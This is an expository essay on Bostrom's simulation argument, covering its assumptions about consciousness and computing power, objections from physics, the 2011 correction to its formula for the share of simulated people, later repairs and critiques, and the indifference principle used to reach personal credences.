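# Bostrom's simulation argument: the 2003 paper, its 2011 correction and its bearing on human extinction

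## What the argument assumes about minds and computers

The simulation argument is a philosophical argument about the future of technological civilizations and about our own place among them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drafted it in 2001 and published it in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003 (volume 53, pages 243–255). It starts from the thought that a civilization far more advanced than ours might use its computers to simulate its ancestors, and that the simulated people might be conscious. If there were very many such simulations, most people with lives like ours would be living inside them. Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, concludes that at least one of three things is true:

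1. Almost no civilizations at our level of development reach a posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running simulations of their ancestors.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in computer simulations.

Bostrom calls a civilization "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that known physical laws and its supplies of matter and energy allow. He sets no date for this, and the argument works equally well if reaching this stage takes hundreds of thousands of years. An ancestor-simulation is a simulation of the whole mental history of a civilization's ancestors, or of people like them, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious.

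The argument leaves open which of the three alternatives is true. Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that one can accept the argument and reject the simulation hypothesis, which is the claim that we live in a simulation. Someone who thinks that civilizations nearly always destroy themselves can do this by accepting (1). But if the argument is sound, nobody can consistently expect our descendants to run great numbers of ancestor-simulations and also be confident that we are not in one.

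The journal printed the paper as *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, while the copy on Bostrom's website uses "You" instead of "We" in the title and has slightly different wording throughout. In both versions, the abstract states the alternatives more personally than the list above. One alternative is that humankind is very likely to go extinct before it becomes posthuman, and another is that we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The body of the paper first derives statements about fractions of civilizations and of people, and it needs further premises to reach conclusions about us.

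### Whether a computer could contain a person

Alternative (3) can be true only if a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. Philosophers call this assumption substrate-independence, the substrate being whatever physical stuff a mind runs on. Bostrom assumes a weak form of it without defending it. It has to be true, but not necessarily true. The argument requires that copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), would be enough to produce experience. It does not require that any program which behaves like a human in all situations has a mind. (Here the website copy is more reliable than the journal version. In the website copy, Bostrom declines to assume that human-like behaviour is "sufficient" for a mind. The journal has "necessary", which does not fit the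 contrast Bostrom goes on to draw.)

Neurotransmitters, growth factors and much else that matters in a brain are smaller than a synapse. Bostrom does not deny their importance, but he assumes that they affect experience only through their effect on the brain's computations. If experience cannot differ without a difference in synaptic discharges, a simulation needs no detail below that level.

Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, think that Bostrom cannot assume even this much. They begin with evidence that the brain may be an analogue device. Neuroscientists once treated a nerve impulse as all or nothing, like a 1 or a 0, but it now appears that impulses of different sizes have different effects, and that neurons also influence one another through continuously varying electromagnetic fields. An analogue device works through changes in the size of a physical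 quantity, such as the volume of mercury in a thermometer. A digital computer can represent the mercury's expansion in numbers without anything inside the computer expanding.

To this they add two theories of consciousness. Panpsychists hold that consciousness, or some precursor of it, is a basic property of matter like mass or charge. Panqualityists hold that qualities such as redness pervade the physical world whether or not anyone experiences them. If either theory is true, a brain may produce experience by manipulating those qualities directly, whereas a digital copy of it would only compute numbers that stand for them. The people in the simulation would then have incoherent experiences or none.

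The analogue evidence is a weak objection by itself. A digital machine can track a continuous quantity very closely, and since neurons are noisy, precision beyond some point presumably makes no difference to what they do. The objection therefore depends mainly on the metaphysics, where Summers and Arvan claim only that panpsychism and panqualityism are serious enough that we cannot simply assume they are false. Even a panpsychist would need a further premise to deny that computers could be conscious. Computer chips are made of matter too, so the panpsychist would have to add that the qualities in them are arranged in the wrong way. Godfrey-Smith (2023) also doubts substrate-independence, which he treats as a matter of degree and thinks there is not much of.

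By contrast, Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, dispute the old objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. A weather model represents a storm only because somebody reads its numbers as pressures and temperatures. But a machine's physical states may affect one another in the same pattern as a brain's do, so that disturbing one would change the rest in the corresponding way. If consciousness depends on this kind of causal organization, Kanai and Ma argue, then any system that has it has the same conscious properties, whatever an observer calls it. A giant lookup table that produced the same behaviour would not qualify, because its inner workings differ.

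This result is conditional. Kanai and Ma do not claim that every simulation is conscious, and they grant that a digital one may fail to be if experience depends on chemistry or electromagnetic fields. They ask sceptics to name the structure that the simulation lacks. Summers and Arvan offer one, so the two papers can both be right in what they claim. They leave open whether experience depends on how a system is organized or on what it is made of, and no experiment has yet settled that. Kanai and Ma also make the requirement slightly stricter than Bostrom's wording suggests, because the hardware must carry the brain's causal pattern in its own states. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of the physical device, argue that an ordinary stored-program computer can simulate another system perfectly and still not meet this requirement. A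 posthuman civilization might build some other kind of hardware.

If substrate-independence is false, a mature civilization could run billions of simulations of its past without creating any conscious people. Alternative (3) would then be false, and since (1) and (2) might be false as well, the argument would no longer show that at least one of the three must hold. The conclusion could still be literally true, because an ancestor-simulation contains conscious people by definition. No civilization would ever run one, so (2), as worded in the abstract, would be true, but for a reason that has nothing to do with what advanced civilizations want.

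Summers and Arvan see one remaining way for (3) to be true, which is that biological brains are wired up to a simulated world, as in the film *The Matrix*. They doubt that anyone would keep great numbers of brains in lives as dull and often as miserable as ours. So if a reader's credence in substrate-independence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) is 0.7, the other 0.3 includes possibilities that the argument does not cover.

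### The computing budget

The estimates of computing power are the paper's only support for the claim that a civilization interested in running simulations would run a very large number of them, and the later formula for the share of simulated people depends on that number. The estimates therefore matter more to the argument than Bostrom suggests when he describes them as philosophically unnecessary and as an incentive for taking the rest seriously.

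There are two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. The first scales up from the part of the retina that enhances contrast, which engineers have reproduced in electronics, and gives about 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. The second is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, and gives 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second. The true figure could be higher if the inner workings of synapses matter, or lower if much of the brain's machinery only compensates for unreliable parts. Bostrom judges that memory is no tighter a constraint than speed.

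Bostrom estimates the available computing power using only designs based on known physics. The engineer Eric Drexler outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second, enough to simulate ten thousand brains even at the highest estimate of what one brain requires. For a computer with the mass of a large planet, Bostrom adopts Robert Bradbury's rough figure of 10^42 operations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a far higher theoretical limit of 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a single kilogram of matter, but the argument does not use it.

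What remains is a multiplication, which Bostrom puts in footnote 10: 100 billion humans, 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per brain per second. Bostrom gives the product as 10^33 to 10^36 operations. Redoing the sum gives a larger number:

10^11 people × 50 years × (3 × 10^7) seconds = 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life

Multiplying that by the number of operations a brain performs per second gives between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37 operations, fifteen times the printed range. Footnote 9 of the journal version has the same factors and exponents, so the error did not originate in the website copy.

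| Operations per brain per second | Operations for all human history | Share of a planet-sized computer's output in one second | Ancestor-simulations per second at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^34 | 0.015 millionths | about 67 million |
| 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^37 | 15 millionths | about 67,000 |

The corrected product affects one sentence in the main text, where Bostrom writes that a planet-sized computer would need under a millionth of its capacity, for a single second, to simulate every human mind in history. This is still true on the retina estimate but false on the synapse estimate, which requires between 1.5 and 15 millionths. The error does not weaken the argument itself, because even on the highest estimate, one such computer running at a millionth of its capacity would finish about two million ancestor-simulations a year, and a posthuman civilization might have a great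 many of these computers.

### Leaving out what nobody sees

These estimates cover only the computing needed to simulate brains. A simulated person also needs a world to live in, and Bostrom argues that this would take little computing because the world has to contain only what its inhabitants would notice. The simulators can omit the fine structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. They can fill in the view through an electron microscope when someone is about to look, since a simulator able to track every brain's beliefs would see the observation coming. If something goes wrong, they can edit the witnesses' memories, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Computers inside the simulation may have to be represented in more detail, down to single logic elements, because their users rely on microscopic events that nobody watches and can check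 the results independently. Bostrom thinks the simulators could manage this, since we do little computing by posthuman standards, but concedes that simulating our computers might one day take more computing than simulating our brains.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the whole environment. He notes that the senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to simulate the cortex, but this limits only how much data the simulators must deliver. They would need further computation to work out what the data should be, so that billions of people agree about what they see and their experiments give consistent results. A planet-sized computer would have ample capacity for this. Even if the world took a million times as much computation as the brains, the computer could simulate a complete human history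 in fifteen seconds, using the highest estimate of the brain's processing rate. The world would have to take about two trillion times as much computation as the brains for one history to occupy the whole machine for a year.

### Objections from physics

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza believes the true requirement is far greater still. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) combines the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information with the holographic principle, under which the area of a region's boundary limits how much information the region can hold. Vazza calculates that encoding the visible universe down to the smallest length in physics would take about 10^109 ergs, but the universe contains only about 3 × 10^78. Encoding the Earth alone at the same resolution would take energy equivalent to all the stars in a globular cluster,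 and about as much again for every time step.

Bostrom had conceded in 2003 that simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level is "obviously infeasible" without new physics. So the calculation that bears most closely on the argument is Vazza's estimate for a coarser Earth, detailed only as far as experiments can probe. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with anything, reach our detectors after crossing the whole planet, and from the most energetic one on record Vazza derives a grain of about 10^-21 centimetres and a time step of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds. Storing such an Earth would take only the energy that the Sun radiates in two minutes. Running it is another matter. With a black hole as the computer, each simulated second would require between 4.2 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^15 seconds of computing, which is about 1.3 million to 100 million years. (Vazza's preprint has 14 million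 for the lower figure, a slip in converting seconds to years.)

The time step accounts for most of the computing time. When Vazza replaces it with the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, each simulated second takes at most a few hours to compute, although the power required would still be that of a galaxy-cluster merger or a bright quasar.

Vazza and Bostrom estimate the computation needed for different kinds of simulation. At one operation per bit per time step, simulating a single second of Vazza's coarse Earth takes about 4 × 10^82 operations, some 10^45 times Bostrom's highest corrected estimate for all of human history. Bostrom replies in the FAQ that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation, including Vazza, miss the point. He argues that a simulation needs only enough detail to make the world look real from inside, with a superintelligent AI inventing details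 on demand and patching inconsistencies. He adds that even if comprehensive simulations were possible, the same resources could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones, so we should not expect to be in a comprehensive one.

This reply succeeds against the neutrino calculation. Physicists know about neutrinos passing through the Earth's core only from detector readings, so a simulator need only supply readings with the right statistics. Vazza concedes in a footnote that a simulator could give astrophysicists fake data with modest extra resources. It is hard to see why a simulator could fake a telescope's data but not a neutrino detector's.

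Vazza makes a better point in the conclusion of the version published in *Frontiers in Physics*. Vazza accepts that the physical limits do not rule out simulating one reader's brain, with everything else a hallucination, but says they do rule out simulating many people. A shared and consistent experience needs a shared model of the world, and that model "quickly escalates" to a detailed Earth once people do experiments. Edge and Brown (2026) replied with a commentary in the same journal. In an accompanying essay, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that Vazza asserts the escalation without arguing for it, and that observers' experiences need to agree only where they actually look.

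They are right that Vazza gives no calculation for this step. But neither they nor Bostrom has calculated how much computing power it would take to keep the world consistent among billions of observers. Until somebody does, the case that simulated scenery needs little computing power rests on the size of the margin. Vazza (2026) stands by the result but describes it as a test of those versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

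A second objection from physics is that a simulated universe is logically impossible, whatever resources are available. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They treat the final theory of physics as a formal system, a finite set of axioms from which a mechanical procedure derives consequences. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this sort that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues infer that a complete account of nature must contain something non-algorithmic, a "truth predicate" that certifies the truths no procedure can derive, and that this operates in the universe itself. They conclude that our universe is not a simulation, because a simulation runs on an algorithm and would have to leave the truth predicate out.

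The inference is weak even for a simulation of the full physics, because a computer can run a system step by step even if some truths about the system can't be proved. For example, a short program can run the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, although no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

Bostrom wrote the reply in the FAQ with Vazza in mind and does not mention this paper, but most of the reply also applies to it. Faizal and colleagues conclude that no simulation could reproduce the full underlying structure of physics, but an ancestor-simulation only has to supply what people observe. Humankind will have made only finitely many observations, each of finite precision, and for any finite record there is a program that prints it. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bostrom discusses a different result, on quantum systems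 that classical computers cannot simulate efficiently, and makes the general point that simulators can produce the appearance of a physical system without computing the physics.

This answer does not address one part of the paper. Faizal and colleagues also use an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human understanding is non-algorithmic, since mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove. If that were so, no program could copy what a brain does, even in a simulation with fake scenery. The objection would then be an attack on substrate-independence, like those of Summers and Arvan. It is not a strong objection, because a mathematician can see that the unprovable statement is true only by trusting that the system is consistent, and nobody can vouch for the consistency of a system complex enough to describe a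 human mind. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the physical side of the proposal, on which uncomputable processes at the smallest scales affect structures inside neurons and so cause consciousness. He finds it stimulating but does not believe it.

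## Counting simulated people: the formula, the 2011 error and the repairs

Bostrom works out f_sim, the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations, from three quantities. f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that become posthuman. f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that have at least some members with the interest and the means to run them. N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.

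If there are 10,000 civilizations, f_P and f_I are both 0.01, and N_I is 1,000,000, then 100 civilizations become posthuman, and one of those is interested in simulating its past and does so a million times. That makes a million simulated histories and 10,000 real ones, or 100 to 1. If every history contains the same number of people, f_sim is 100/101, about 0.99, even though only one civilization in 10,000 runs any simulations.

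In general there are f_P × f_I × N_I simulated histories for each real one. Bostrom writes H for the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman, and uses the same H for a simulated history:

f_sim = (f_P f_I N_I H) / (f_P f_I N_I H + H) = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The three alternatives follow from the size of N_I. If fewer than 99% of people live in simulations, f_P × f_I × N_I must be less than 99. If N_I is a million, f_P × f_I is below 0.000099, so at least one of the fractions is below 0.01. If N_I is a trillion, at least one is below 0.00001. Either almost no civilizations become posthuman, which is (1), or almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running simulations, which is (2). Bostrom remarks that the more simulations the interested civilizations run, the rarer such civilizations must be for (2) to be true.

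This conclusion does not follow if N_I is small. Suppose half of all civilizations become posthuman, half of those are interested in running simulations, and each interested civilization runs two. There is then one simulated history for every two real ones, so a third of all people live in simulations and all three alternatives are false. The algebra therefore rules out very little without the premise about computing power.

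Even that premise is not quite enough for Bostrom's argument, because computing power limits how many simulations a civilization can run, whereas N_I is the number it does run. A civilization might run ten, learn what it wanted to know and stop. In the paper's abstract, Bostrom covers this case by wording (2) in terms of running "a significant number" of simulations, so a civilization that stops at ten counts towards (2). This leaves open how many simulations are significant.

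### Aliens and nested simulations

The forum post *Simulation Argument errors* objects that the two sides of the formula count different things. f_sim concerns people with human-type experiences, but f_P and f_I concern all civilizations at our technological level, some of which may be nothing like us. Suppose 90% of civilizations become posthuman and 90% of those simulate their ancestors in vast numbers, but all the posthuman civilizations are swarm intelligences with no experiences like ours, and species like us always die out before reaching that stage. Then f_P and f_I are both high, but no simulation contains anyone with human-type experiences.

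The objection is correct, but it is easily answered by restricting the count to civilizations whose members have experiences like ours, which leaves the algebra unchanged. Propositions (1) and (2) then apply only to those civilizations, and in the example (1) is true of them. This restriction loses little, since we mainly want (1) to tell us how civilizations like ours fare. The post also notes that f_sim leaves out simulations of humans that are not ancestor-simulations, so the formula gives a minimum for the share of simulated people. Bostrom explains in the FAQ that he kept to ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there. It is less clear how to reason about one's own chances among observers who differ greatly from one another.

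Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) offer a more ambitious challenge in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, where they count people by computing power instead of by histories. They multiply the fraction of individuals who have mature computing technology by the share of their computing that these individuals devote to simulating minds, and by the number of brains that one individual's computers could run. The product, x, is the number of simulated people per real person, so the simulated share is again x/(x + 1). They expect x to be enormous if advanced civilizations exist and are interested in simulating minds. A computer with the mass of a human brain, using a billionth of the theoretical capacity of its matter, could run 1.4 × 10^25 brains.

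If simulated people develop mature technology and run simulations of their own, the computer outside has to do that work too. The computation needed for each simulated person, measured in brains' worth, therefore rises from 1 to at least 1 + x. Each level of simulation now holds at most x/(1 + x) times as many people as the level above it, and fewer still because simulating one operation takes more than one physical operation. If it takes two, each level has less than half the population of the one above, so more than half of all people across all levels are real.

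The calculation is sound for simulations that continue after their inhabitants become posthuman. An ancestor-simulation in Bostrom's formula covers only the period before that, when people do little computing. Bostrom also replies in his FAQ that simulators could stop their creatures from using too much computing power, or end the simulation soon after they do. Most simulated civilizations would then never run simulations themselves, and x would stay large.

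### The error

H cancels out of the formula only because Bostrom uses it for both the average population of all civilizations, when counting real people, and the population of a simulated history, when counting simulated people. Simulated histories are copies of the civilizations that run simulations, whose populations may be far from average. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki, a mathematician at the Jagiellonian University, reported the mistake in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), eight years after the formula was published and after it had attracted several commentaries.

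They demonstrate it with imaginary universes. In a variant of their examples, 99 civilizations become posthuman after 10^11 people (100 billion) have lived in each, and each runs 1,000 ancestor-simulations. One other civilization has 10^18 people over its whole history and never becomes posthuman.

Here f_P is 0.99, f_I is 1 and N_I is 1,000, so the formula gives 990/991, or 99.9% simulated. Counting the people directly gives a very different answer:

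Simulated people: 99 × 1,000 × 10^11 = 9.9 × 10^15

Real people: 10^18 + 99 × 10^11 ≈ 10^18

In this example, only about 1% of people live in simulations, even though nearly all civilizations become posthuman and all of those run simulations. Propositions (1), (2) and (3) are therefore all false. The formula fails because it uses the average population, Bostrom's H, as the number of people in each simulation. The one giant civilization raises that average to about 10^16, but each simulation contains only 10^11 people.

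Multiplying each f_P f_I N_I by the average population of a simulated history divided by the average population of a real one corrects the formula. In the example this ratio is 0.00001, which reduces 990 simulated people per real person to 0.0099. The correction threatens the argument only if the ratio is tiny, which would happen if the civilizations that go on to run simulations pass through their earlier history unusually fast or with unusually few people. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard avoid the problem by weighting each civilization by its population when they add up different civilizations.

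### The first repair: no astronomical differences in population

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs, either of which they consider sufficient. The first is to assume that civilizations that never run many simulations do not have, on average, astronomically more people before the posthuman stage than those that run many. As an example, they allow up to a million times as many.

To show how weak this assumption is, Bostrom and Kulczycki suppose that simulating civilizations rarely have far fewer than 100 billion people, about the number of humans born so far. For the assumption to fail, the other civilizations would then need to average more than 10^17 people each. With a steady population of 20 billion, that would take five million generations, or about 100 million years. They think this is ample time for a species like ours to go extinct or become posthuman.

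That seems right for a species confined to one planet. But the assumption is about an average, which a few very large civilizations can dominate. If one non-simulating civilization in a thousand spread over many planets and reached 10^21 people without ever becoming posthuman, the average for the whole group would be at least 10^18, ten times the limit. We have no evidence that such civilizations exist and little evidence that they don't.

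The appendix proves that the assumption restores the conclusion. A civilization is "simulating" if it runs at least N ancestor-simulations, where N is a large number, at least 9,900. All others are non-simulating, including posthuman ones that run fewer than N. There are s simulating and n non-simulating civilizations. The proof assumes that only finitely many people ever live, and that the average population of the non-simulating civilizations is at most N/1,000,000 times that of the simulating ones. "Almost all" means at least 99% throughout.

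1. Each simulating civilization produces at least N simulated copies of its own population. By the assumption about populations, the number of real people per simulated person is then at most 1/N + (n/s)/1,000,000.
2. If at least 99% of people are simulated, (3) is true and the proof is finished. If not, there is more than one real person for every 99 simulated ones, so 1/N + (n/s)/1,000,000 is greater than 1/99. Since 1/N is at most 1/9,900, and 1/99 − 1/9,900 = 1/100, n/s must be greater than 10,000. There are more than 10,000 non-simulating civilizations for every simulating one.
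3. Some of these non-simulating civilizations may be posthuman. If there are at least 99 posthuman ones for every simulating civilization, then at most 1% of posthuman civilizations run N simulations or more, and (2) is true.
4. If there are fewer than 99, then more than 9,900 civilizations never become posthuman for every one that simulates. They make up at least 99% of all civilizations, and (1) is true.

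The published proof ends with the words "the third statement of the simulation argument holds". This is a slip, since the last step proves the first statement.

### How many simulations are "significant"?

The proof has a more serious defect. In an unpublished draft, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, Wehr (2017) points out that the main text and the appendix make different assumptions. The main text allows populations to differ by a factor of one million, whereas the appendix allows a factor of N/1,000,000. The two versions agree only when N is a trillion. With N at its minimum of 9,900, the appendix version requires non-simulating civilizations to have, on average, less than a hundredth of the population of simulating ones, which is a strong assumption.

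Repeating the proof with the assumption in the text shows how large N has to be. Steps 3 and 4 require at least 9,999 non-simulating civilizations for every simulating one (99 posthuman and 9,900 that never become posthuman). To guarantee this, N must exceed 99 × (1 + 1,000,000 × 9,999), which is 989,901,000,099, or about 0.99 trillion. Wehr also proves that no smaller bound is enough, by describing a universe in which N equals the bound and all three alternatives are false.

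Wehr's general result covers other thresholds and population ratios. Let d be the largest permitted ratio between the average populations. At the threshold where (1) begins to count as true, k1 civilizations fail to become posthuman for each one that succeeds. At the threshold for (2), k2 posthuman civilizations run fewer than N simulations for each one that runs at least N. At the threshold for (3), there are k3 simulated people for each real one. The argument works if N is greater than d × k3 × (k1 + k2 + k1k2) + k3. A threshold of 99% makes the corresponding k equal to 99, and a threshold of 50% makes it 1.

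| Largest permitted population ratio (d) | Thresholds for (1), (2) and (3) | N must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99%, 99%, 99% | 990,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99%, 99%, 99% | 989,901,000,099 |
| 1 | 99%, 50%, 50% | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 99%, 50%, 50% | 199,000,001 |

A posthuman civilization could easily run a trillion simulations if Bostrom's 2003 estimates of computing power are roughly right. On the corrected figures, one planet-sized computer at full power could simulate the brains for a trillion human histories in four hours to six months. Using a millionth of its capacity, it would take about 500 to 500,000 years. Bostrom and Kulczycki mention that a civilization might last for millions of years and colonize millions of planets.

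This change weakens (2), which now means only that few posthuman civilizations run as many as a trillion simulations. That could be true even if every one of them ran a billion, and it would be odd to describe such civilizations as uninterested in their ancestors. Wehr concludes that the argument is persuasive largely because it uses vague words like "significant" and "astronomically large", which readers can take in a strong sense in one place and a weak sense in another.

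This criticism of the wording is fair, but it does less damage to the idea. Suppose that 2% of civilizations become posthuman and run a billion simulations each, and that the other 98% each have a million times as many people. At the 99% thresholds, (1) and (3) are both false, and (2) is true only because no civilization runs a trillion simulations. Yet about 95% of all people live in simulations. In cases like this, a somewhat weaker version of (3) may still be true.

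### The second repair: counting only people at our place in history

The other repair needs no assumption about total populations. Bostrom and Kulczycki propose counting only people who are at roughly the same point in their world's history as we are in ours. We know roughly where that point is even if we don't know whether our world is simulated. For example, the industrial revolution began a couple of centuries ago, and the first processor to run at one megahertz appeared in living memory.

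For their main example, they define a "computer age birth rank". The person born closest in time to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor has rank 1, the next closest has rank 2, and so on. Suppose your rank is one billion. No history, real or simulated, can contain more than one person of that rank, however many people live in it. In the universe with the giant civilization, there are 99,000 simulated histories and 100 real ones. If each contains a person of rank one billion, 99.9% of the people with that rank live in simulations. The original formula gave the same figure, which was wrong as a share of all people but is right if every history contributes one person.

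The fact about our position has to meet three conditions:

- (i) A substantial fraction of the histories that lead to large numbers of simulations contain somebody of whom it is true.
- (ii) Among histories that contain any such people, those that do not lead to simulations do not contain vastly more of them on average.
- (iii) We have no "defeater", meaning no further information that enables us to tell that we are not in a simulation.

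Birth rank satisfies (ii) automatically, and it plausibly satisfies (i), since a civilization that simulates its ancestors has presumably built a one-megahertz processor and had a billion births at some point. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example of what would defeat (iii). Suppose we had reason to believe that every civilization that ever runs ancestor-simulations does so within a year of building its first such processor, and that it shuts down any simulation whose inhabitants have not run their own within a few years of building theirs. We have had these processors for decades and still cannot run ancestor-simulations, so we would have evidence that we are not in one. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no actual grounds for believing this.

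Wehr criticizes conditions (i) and (iii). Condition (i) should compare two fractions, because people of our rank might exist in most non-simulating histories but in only some simulating ones. This correction matters little unless the fractions differ enormously. If a tenth of simulating histories contain a person of our rank, the comparison is off by a factor of ten at most, which a large N offsets.

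Wehr's complaint about (iii) is that we know more about ourselves than our birth rank, including that we live on a single planet with enough nuclear weapons to devastate it. If civilizations in that position seldom survive to run simulations, there are fewer simulated people in that position too, so any evidence that our civilization is likely to destroy itself is also evidence that we are not simulated. Wehr is right that a description of our position should include such facts, but they would reverse the count only if they made survival very unlikely. If only one nuclear-armed civilization in a thousand survived and ran simulations, and it ran a million of them, simulated people in nuclear-armed worlds would still outnumber real ones by about a thousand to one, provided the populations were similar.

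Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, similarly counts only people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. Thomas also identifies a tension in choosing whom to count. A loose description of our position, such as birth rank, fits a great many simulated people but omits things we know about ourselves that may bear on whether we are simulated. A detailed description omits little of this evidence, but few simulated people may fit it.

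Bostrom and Kulczycki mention a third repair based on the doomsday argument, under which our early place in history is evidence that far fewer people are still to come than we might expect, but they prefer not to rely on it. Both of their own repairs assume a finite world. In an infinite world there may be infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many real ones, which leaves the fraction f_sim undefined. Bostrom suggests in the FAQ replacing it with the fraction inside a sphere around the computer that ultimately runs our simulation, as the sphere grows without limit.

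## From the share of simulated people to your own chances

Suppose that (3) is true, and almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. You could still be one of the exceptions. To get from the share of simulated people to your own case, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Cr means credence, SIM means the simulation hypothesis, and the vertical bar means "given that". If you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no evidence that your own experiences are more likely than other people's to come from a brain or a computer, your credence that you are simulated should be x.

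This is easiest to accept when all the minds are exactly alike, with the same experiences and the same information, because nothing you know could then tell you which of them you are. Bostrom also needs it to hold for minds that are alike only in being typically human, and he supports this with an analogy. Suppose that 60% of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk DNA", and that its effects, if any, can't be detected without a gene test. If you have not had the test, your credence that you carry the sequence should be 60%. Carriers have different minds and lives from non-carriers, but only because everybody differs from everybody else. These differences don't matter as long as none of them is known to correlate with the sequence.

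He also argues that if everybody bet on whether they were in a simulation, and nearly everybody was, almost everyone who followed the principle would win and almost everyone who bet the other way would lose. He then imagines a series of cases in which 98%, 99%, 99.9% and 99.9999% of people are simulated. At 100% you could deduce that you are simulated, so your credence should approach certainty as the share approaches 100%. This second argument supports only part of the principle, because a credence that stayed at 0.5 until the share reached 99% and then climbed steeply would also end in certainty.

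### What the principle does not assume

Philosophers distrust indifference principles because the best-known one, associated with Laplace, gives contradictory answers. It assigns equal probability to hypotheses when we have no evidence favouring any of them. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and you know nothing else about them. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. The most famous puzzle of this kind is Bertrand's paradox. Bostrom's principle avoids such puzzles because it applies only to which person you are within a given population. It does not determine how to divide your credence among (1), (2) and (3).

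The doomsday argument requires a much stronger assumption, that you should regard yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose you think the final total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. Under the assumption, the chance of having your particular place in the order of births is one in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and one in 200 trillion if the larger one is. The first chance is a thousand times greater, so your credence in the smaller total should rise from 1/2 to 1,000/1,001. Bostrom objects that this treats us as a random sample of past, present and future people even though we know that we live in the early twenty-first century. The bland principle applies only when we have no information about which group we belong to.

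Aranyosi (2004), in *The doomsday simulation argument*, agrees that Bostrom's principle is weaker than the doomsday argument's, and Lewis (2011), in *A note on the Simulation Argument*, judges the simulation argument the better of the two arguments. Richmond disagrees in *Why doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments*, and argues that no indifference principle is needed to argue against our being simulated. But someone can reject the doomsday argument because we know our place in history and still accept Bostrom's step, since we don't know whether that history is simulated.

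A common objection is that we may simply live before any simulations exist. The podcaster Joe Rogan pressed it on Bostrom in 2019, and it became known as Rogan's "fourth option". Bostrom replies that we might indeed be in such an early generation, but that the question is how probable this is. If simulated people will eventually far outnumber real ones, and none of them can tell which generation they belong to, nearly everyone who guesses "early" will be wrong. The absence of ancestor-simulations around us does not help, because people in a simulated 2026 would not find any either. The calendar inside a simulation gives no information about the date outside it. (The second repair makes this explicit by counting only people at our place in history.)

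### Weatherson's suman

In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), the philosopher Brian Weatherson accepts the argument up to this point. He expects conscious simulated people to far outnumber humans, but argues that we may still be confident of being human.

Weatherson begins by observing that Bostrom's principle seems plausible as an instance of a more general one: if you know what fraction of people like you have a property, your credence that you have it should equal that fraction. This general principle is obviously false when you have particular information about yourself. For example, you may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that you do. The principle could be limited to properties that you don't know whether you have, but Weatherson uses a made-up property to show that this version is false too.

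He imagines a perfectly rational person called Rat, who knows that more than 90% of people like her are simulated. Last night Rat stubbed her toe while sitting in a rocking chair, drinking vodka, watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens and thinking about the simulation argument. Anyone who has ever had an experience almost exactly like this is a "C". Rat knows that she is a C and is very confident that nobody else is. Weatherson then defines two new kinds of people:

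- A *suman* is a human who is a C, or a simulated person who is not a C.
- A *him* is a simulated person who is a C, or a human who is not a C.

Hardly anyone is a C, so nearly all simulated people are sumans, and sumans make up more than 85% of the population. Rat does not know whether she is simulated, so she does not know whether she is a suman. By the general principle, her credence should be above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a suman. Her credence that she is both must then be above 0.9 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75. But a simulated person is a suman only if she is not a C, so Rat's credence that she is a C must be below 0.25. This is absurd, since she knows she is a C.

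The natural reply is that Rat has relevant information, because she is a C and so can be a suman only if she is human. Weatherson answers that the definitions also work in reverse, since a human is either a suman who is a C or a him who is not. Being a C therefore seems just as relevant to whether Rat is human as to whether she is a suman. He concludes that no purely formal restriction will rule out the made-up property without also ruling out being simulated.

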